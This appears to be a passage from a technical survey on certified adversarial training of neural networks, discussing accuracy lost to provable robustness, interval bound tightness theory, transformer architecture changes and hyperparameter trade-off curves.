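The text tasks seem to lose less accuracy partly because they have fewer classes. Guessing gets about 50% on SST-2 and IMDB but only 10% on CIFAR-10. Certified training lost 21% of the accuracy above guessing on IMDB, more than the 15% it lost on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 with AD-CERT. It lost 11% on SST-2 and 46% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 with MTL-IBP.

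### Why the loss on SST-2 looks small

The small SST-2 transformer was not pretrained, so it had little accuracy to lose. Even the ordinarily trained LSTM in the same experiments was 6.4 points more accurate than the certified transformer.

The accuracy loss is larger when measured against a pretrained transformer. In the ART experiments described earlier, Bouri and colleagues' ordinarily fine-tuned BERT reached 92.1% on IMDB reviews. The certified convolutional network on IMDB loses about 11 points against BERT, instead of 8. The gap on SST-2 is probably even larger, because the baseline there is only 82.0%. Nobody has certified a pretrained text transformer this way, so anyone who wants a deterministic guarantee today also has to give up pretraining. The 3.5 points don't include the accuracy lost by doing that.

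Some of the accuracy loss on IMDB and SNLI may come from training for a stronger guarantee than the one in the table. Jia and colleagues trained the classifier against every listed substitute for a word but tested it only against those that a language model scored as plausible in context. They trained on the full list so that the classifier would not specialise in one language model's scores.

### The price of robustness and the price of a proof

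Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, but most of the loss on CIFAR-10 comes from making the network's robustness provable. At 2/255, the PGD-trained network in *CTBENCH* reached 88.7%, 2.6 points below the ordinary network, and the AD-CERT network was another 9.5 points lower. At 8/255, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 12.6 points and MTL-IBP lowered it by a further 24.4.

The extra loss of accuracy does not make the networks harder to fool. At 8/255, the best adversarially trained network withstood strong attacks on 42.5% of test images, compared with 36.0% for MTL-IBP. However, the 42.5% is only an upper limit on that network's worst-case accuracy, and the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images it tried, given 1,000 seconds for each.

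AD-CERT tries to keep more of the adversarially trained network's accuracy. It first trains a teacher with PGD, then trains a student of the same architecture on

(1 − α) × distillation loss + α × IBP loss

The distillation loss measures how far the student's class probabilities on an attacked image are from the teacher's probabilities on the original. If the teacher gives 70% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the student's logits for those classes should differ by ln 7, or about 1.9. With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no finite target. Melis and colleagues suggest that having one makes the loss smoother. Still, their student was 19.9 points less accurate at 8/255 than its teacher, whose clean accuracy was only 73.6%.

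The remaining loss is not a hard limit set by the task. SortNet, an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1, reached 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255. The ReLU networks in Melis and colleagues' comparison reached at most 35.8% certified accuracy.

### What tight bounds demand of the weights

The most developed explanation of the price of a proof comes from Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. They argue that IBP training acts as a strong regulariser, meaning that it restricts which weights a network can use. They measure the restriction with a quantity they call tightness:

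tightness = width of the narrowest interval that contains every true output / width of the interval from IBP

A value of 1 means that IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means that it is useless.

Their theory starts with deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no activation functions between them. For two layers and an input radius ε, the radius of the output is

- narrowest possible: |W₂W₁|ε
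- IBP: |W₂||W₁|ε

IBP can overestimate the radius because it drops the weights' minus signs at each layer, before terms can cancel in later layers. For example, if a network computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ in its first layer and adds them in its second, the output is 2x₁ and its true radius is 2ε. IBP gives 4ε because it counts x₂ twice, even though its two contributions cancel. The tightness, which is the true radius divided by IBP's, is 0.5.

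IBP is exact only if, for each input and each output, all the paths between them through the hidden units change the output in the same direction, so that their effects never cancel. Non-negative weights satisfy this condition, but so do some other weights.

Even so, the condition rules out most networks. Suppose two features feed two class logits through nonzero weights. If the first feature raises both logits and the second raises one of them, the second must raise both too, so the network cannot use it to raise one logit and lower the other. In a network with d inputs and d outputs, at most 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely, or 199 of 10,000 when d = 100.

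Setting weights to zero or switching units off leaves fewer paths through the network, so some of these restrictions no longer apply. This may be one reason certified networks in *CTBENCH* have sparser activations than other networks.

### Depth, width and radius

A two-layer linear network with n hidden units and random weights has a tightness of about √(π/(2n)) before training. For n = 500 this is 0.056, so IBP's intervals are about 18 times too wide. Each further pair of layers multiplies the tightness by at most the same factor, so a six-layer network of this width has a tightness below 0.0002. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the tightness, because it scales the exact and IBP widths equally. The special starting weights described earlier therefore stop intervals from growing but don't make them tighter.

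ReLU networks behave similarly, though the starting tightness of a wide two-layer ReLU network is higher by a factor of about √2. Mao and colleagues measure tightness for a very small perturbation around each input, so that every ReLU stays either on or off. On a small convolutional network, this approximation was within about 0.5% of the exact value for perturbations up to the training radius of 0.05.

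IBP training then raises the tightness. Mao and colleagues proved this for linear networks under certain conditions on the gradients and observed it in convolutional networks. As they increased the training radius on CIFAR-10 to 0.05, IBP training raised the tightness of a three-layer network to 0.98, while PGD training barely changed it. The table gives their results for a four-layer network, with some accuracies taken from earlier publications. COLT uses no IBP bounds, IBP-R uses them as a weak penalty, and SABR passes only a small box around an adversarial example through the network.

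| Training | Tightness at 2/255 | Clean / certified | Tightness at 8/255 | Clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% / not given | 0.007 | 69.3% / not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% / 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% / 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% / 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% / 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% / 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% / 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% / 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% / 31.0% |

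At both perturbation radii, clean accuracy falls as the IBP bounds get tighter. At 2/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy has a tightness of only 0.033, so a strong verifier can certify well without tight IBP bounds. At 8/255, the two networks with the tightest bounds have the highest certified accuracy.

The methods in the table also differ in other ways, so the table cannot show that tightness causes the loss of accuracy. A better test changes only the size of SABR's box. When Mao and colleagues shrank the box at 2/255, tightness fell sharply, and both clean and certified accuracy rose until the box was 40% of its full size. Below that, certified accuracy fell. The newer methods in the first table also push the network less toward tight intervals, which explains why they lose about half as much accuracy as IBP at 2/255.

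Depth and width have different effects after training. With IBP training at 2/255, the share of training images certified by IBP peaked at seven layers and then dropped. Tightness fell up to that depth and rose beyond it, which suggests that training restricted the deeper networks more. Widening the seven-layer network kept helping up to 16 times the standard width, with diminishing returns.

Doubling the width raised certified accuracy on test images only slightly at 2/255, from 55.9% to 56.2% for IBP and from 62.8% to 63.3% for SABR. Mao and colleagues write that wider networks did better in every setting, but in their own results IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 fell from 34.2% to 34.0%.

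### How far the theory reaches into attention

The proofs cover linear networks and, in part, ReLU networks. They apply most directly to a transformer's feedforward layers. They also have some bearing on the path through the values, because attention is linear in the values once the attention weights are fixed. Those weights are never negative, so the averaging itself adds no cancellation.

The value path, however, contains a bottleneck. In GPT-2 small, each head compresses token vectors from 768 entries to 64, and another matrix expands the result back to 768. Mao and colleagues analyse a random projection of this kind. With these sizes, IBP would widen the intervals by a factor of about 41, and the best possible box would widen them by a factor of about 6. Trained value matrices are not random projections, so these factors are only a rough guide to a transformer at the start of training.

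The theory does not cover the query-key product or softmax, but the same sign test shows that softmax is a harder case than a linear layer. Take a query entry that affects the scores of tokens 1 and 2, in a text with at least one more token:

- Token 1's weight rises with its own score and falls with token 2's. To avoid cancellation, the query entry has to move the two scores in opposite directions.
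- Token 3's weight falls when either score rises. To avoid cancellation, the query entry has to move the two scores in the same direction.

IBP can be exact for all the attention weights only if each query entry affects at most one score, which would make attention almost useless. A linear layer can satisfy the condition for exactness if its weights have the right signs. If IBP training pushes attention towards exact bounds as it does convolutional layers, it should make the scores less and less sensitive to the input, which agrees with the flattening predicted earlier from the gradients.

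### Larger networks still underfit

If certified training restricts the weights, the network should fit even its training data poorly, and adding units should help less than usual. Jia and colleagues found both effects with their convolutional review classifier. They considered whether the substitutions add noise to the data, but pointed out that a large enough network should memorise noisy data too.

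The regularisation explanation fits this result better, because each added layer adds sign conditions. The CIFAR-10 results for depth agree with theirs, but those for width are more encouraging. The difference may come from the task, or from how the text classifier already depends on its word vectors.

However, *CTBENCH* reports that image networks trained with published settings often overfitted strongly instead of underfitting. It corrected this by penalising large weights more heavily until training and validation accuracy roughly matched. Some of the accuracy lost in older image experiments therefore came from poor tuning, which is easier to fix than a restriction built into the bound.

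### What the change of architecture costs

Certifying a transformer usually means altering it first, most often by removing the division from layer normalisation. This alteration lowers accuracy, separately from the effect of the certified loss. The drop was at most one percentage point in the small text classifiers described earlier, but it could be larger in a deep transformer.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tested this on a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, aiming to make parts of the model simple enough for a solver to check. The model already had two other changes. It used sparsemax, which is piecewise linear and can set attention weights to exactly zero, instead of softmax. It also used LeakyReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, instead of the usual smooth activation function.

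Somani then fine-tuned the model for 5,000 steps. During the first 3,400 steps, Somani replaced the 25 layer normalisations one at a time with affine maps that divide by a fixed number instead of the current standard deviation. Each map could then be merged into the next layer. The table shows the loss on held-out web text, where lower is better.

| Model | Loss | Increase over the ordinary model |
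|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.1340 | |
| Sparsemax | 3.1973 | 0.0633 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU | 3.1969 | 0.0629 |
| Sparsemax and LeakyReLU, without layer normalisation | 3.2056 | 0.0716 |
| BandNorm in place of layer normalisation | 3.3180 | 0.1840 |

Removing layer normalisation added only 0.0087 to the loss, a 0.9% rise in perplexity, which measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. Most of the total increase came from sparsemax, which interval training does not need because softmax already has an interval rule. Somani also trained from scratch with BandNorm, a normalisation without division, which raised the loss far more. It seems better to train with layer normalisation and remove it later than to train with a substitute.

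The true harm from removing layer normalisation may be somewhat greater than 0.0087, because the model without it was trained for 5,000 more steps than the original, which could have offset part of the harm. The result also comes from a single run. But Somani cites earlier work that removed layer normalisation from ordinary GPT-2 models with little loss, so the finding does not depend on sparsemax.

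Replacing attention in two of the model's 144 heads raised the loss about four times as much as removing all 25 layer normalisations. Somani replaced it with fixed rules that choose tokens by identity and position, which eliminates the query-key product in those heads. After Somani retrained only the matrices that read and write the heads' values, perplexity was 25.6, up from 24.7. The comparison with layer normalisation is rough because the rest of the model stayed frozen and could not adapt.

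None of these models had certified training, so the experiment measures only how the architecture affects accuracy. It suggests that removing the division from layer normalisation reduces accuracy little, even in a twelve-layer model. Xu and colleagues' SST-2 accuracies of 82.0% and 78.5% presumably both come from a transformer without the division. If so, training with the certified loss accounts for the whole 3.5-point difference.

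### Why one pair of accuracies is not enough

Every method in the first table has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and each row reports the results for one choice of settings. At 8/255, AD-CERT has 0.4 points more certified accuracy than MTL-IBP but 0.6 points less clean accuracy, so those two rows alone cannot show which method is better.

Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare whole trade-off curves instead. Each method's curve contains the configurations that none of its other configurations beat on both measures. To find it, they ran an automatic search three times for each method and benchmark, with 100 training runs each time. The search covered general settings such as the learning rate, as well as the ramp-up length and the loss weights. It used quick bounds to estimate certified accuracy and ran the slow verifier only on the best candidates.

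The curves change the ranking of methods:

- **CIFAR-10 at 2/255.** SABR does best when clean accuracy matters more, and MTL-IBP gives slightly stronger guarantees. CROWN-IBP gained almost six points of clean accuracy over its best published result.
- **CIFAR-10 at 8/255.** All four methods contribute to the best combined curve, and the differences are small. IBP and CROWN-IBP lead at the end with higher clean accuracy.
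- **Tiny ImageNet at 1/255.** MTL-IBP improved by about two points on both measures over earlier results.

Poor tuning had made the older methods look worse than they are. For plain IBP, the better settings weighted the ordinary loss more heavily and kept it for longer than earlier work had. Progress at the larger radius has largely stalled.

Reimplementing a method can also change its results by more than the gains that researchers report as progress. CC-DIST, another method that learns from an adversarially trained teacher, originally reached 81.6% clean and 64.6% certified accuracy at 2/255. When Melis and colleagues ran it with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy was 59.8%. They acknowledge that more tuning might close some of the gap.

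Published accuracies are probably too high as well. Kaulen and colleagues note that many researchers choose their settings on the same test images they report results for. When Kaulen's group instead chose settings on a held-out fifth of the training data, every curve got worse. Some of that drop could come from training on fewer images, but choosing settings on the test images would inflate results anyway.

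Text classifiers have been studied much less in this way. Jia and colleagues traced a trade-off curve for their convolutional review classifier by varying the final weight on the certified loss from 0.01 to 1. Giving up some clean accuracy made the classifier much more robust, a gain that data augmentation could not match even with 64 altered copies of each review. But they measured robustness with their genetic attack, so the curve does not show how much clean accuracy is lost for a given level of certified robustness. Results for the SST-2 transformer cover only a few configurations, all within a point of each other in clean accuracy. Its full trade-off curve is therefore unknown, and better settings could well reduce the 3.5-point loss.
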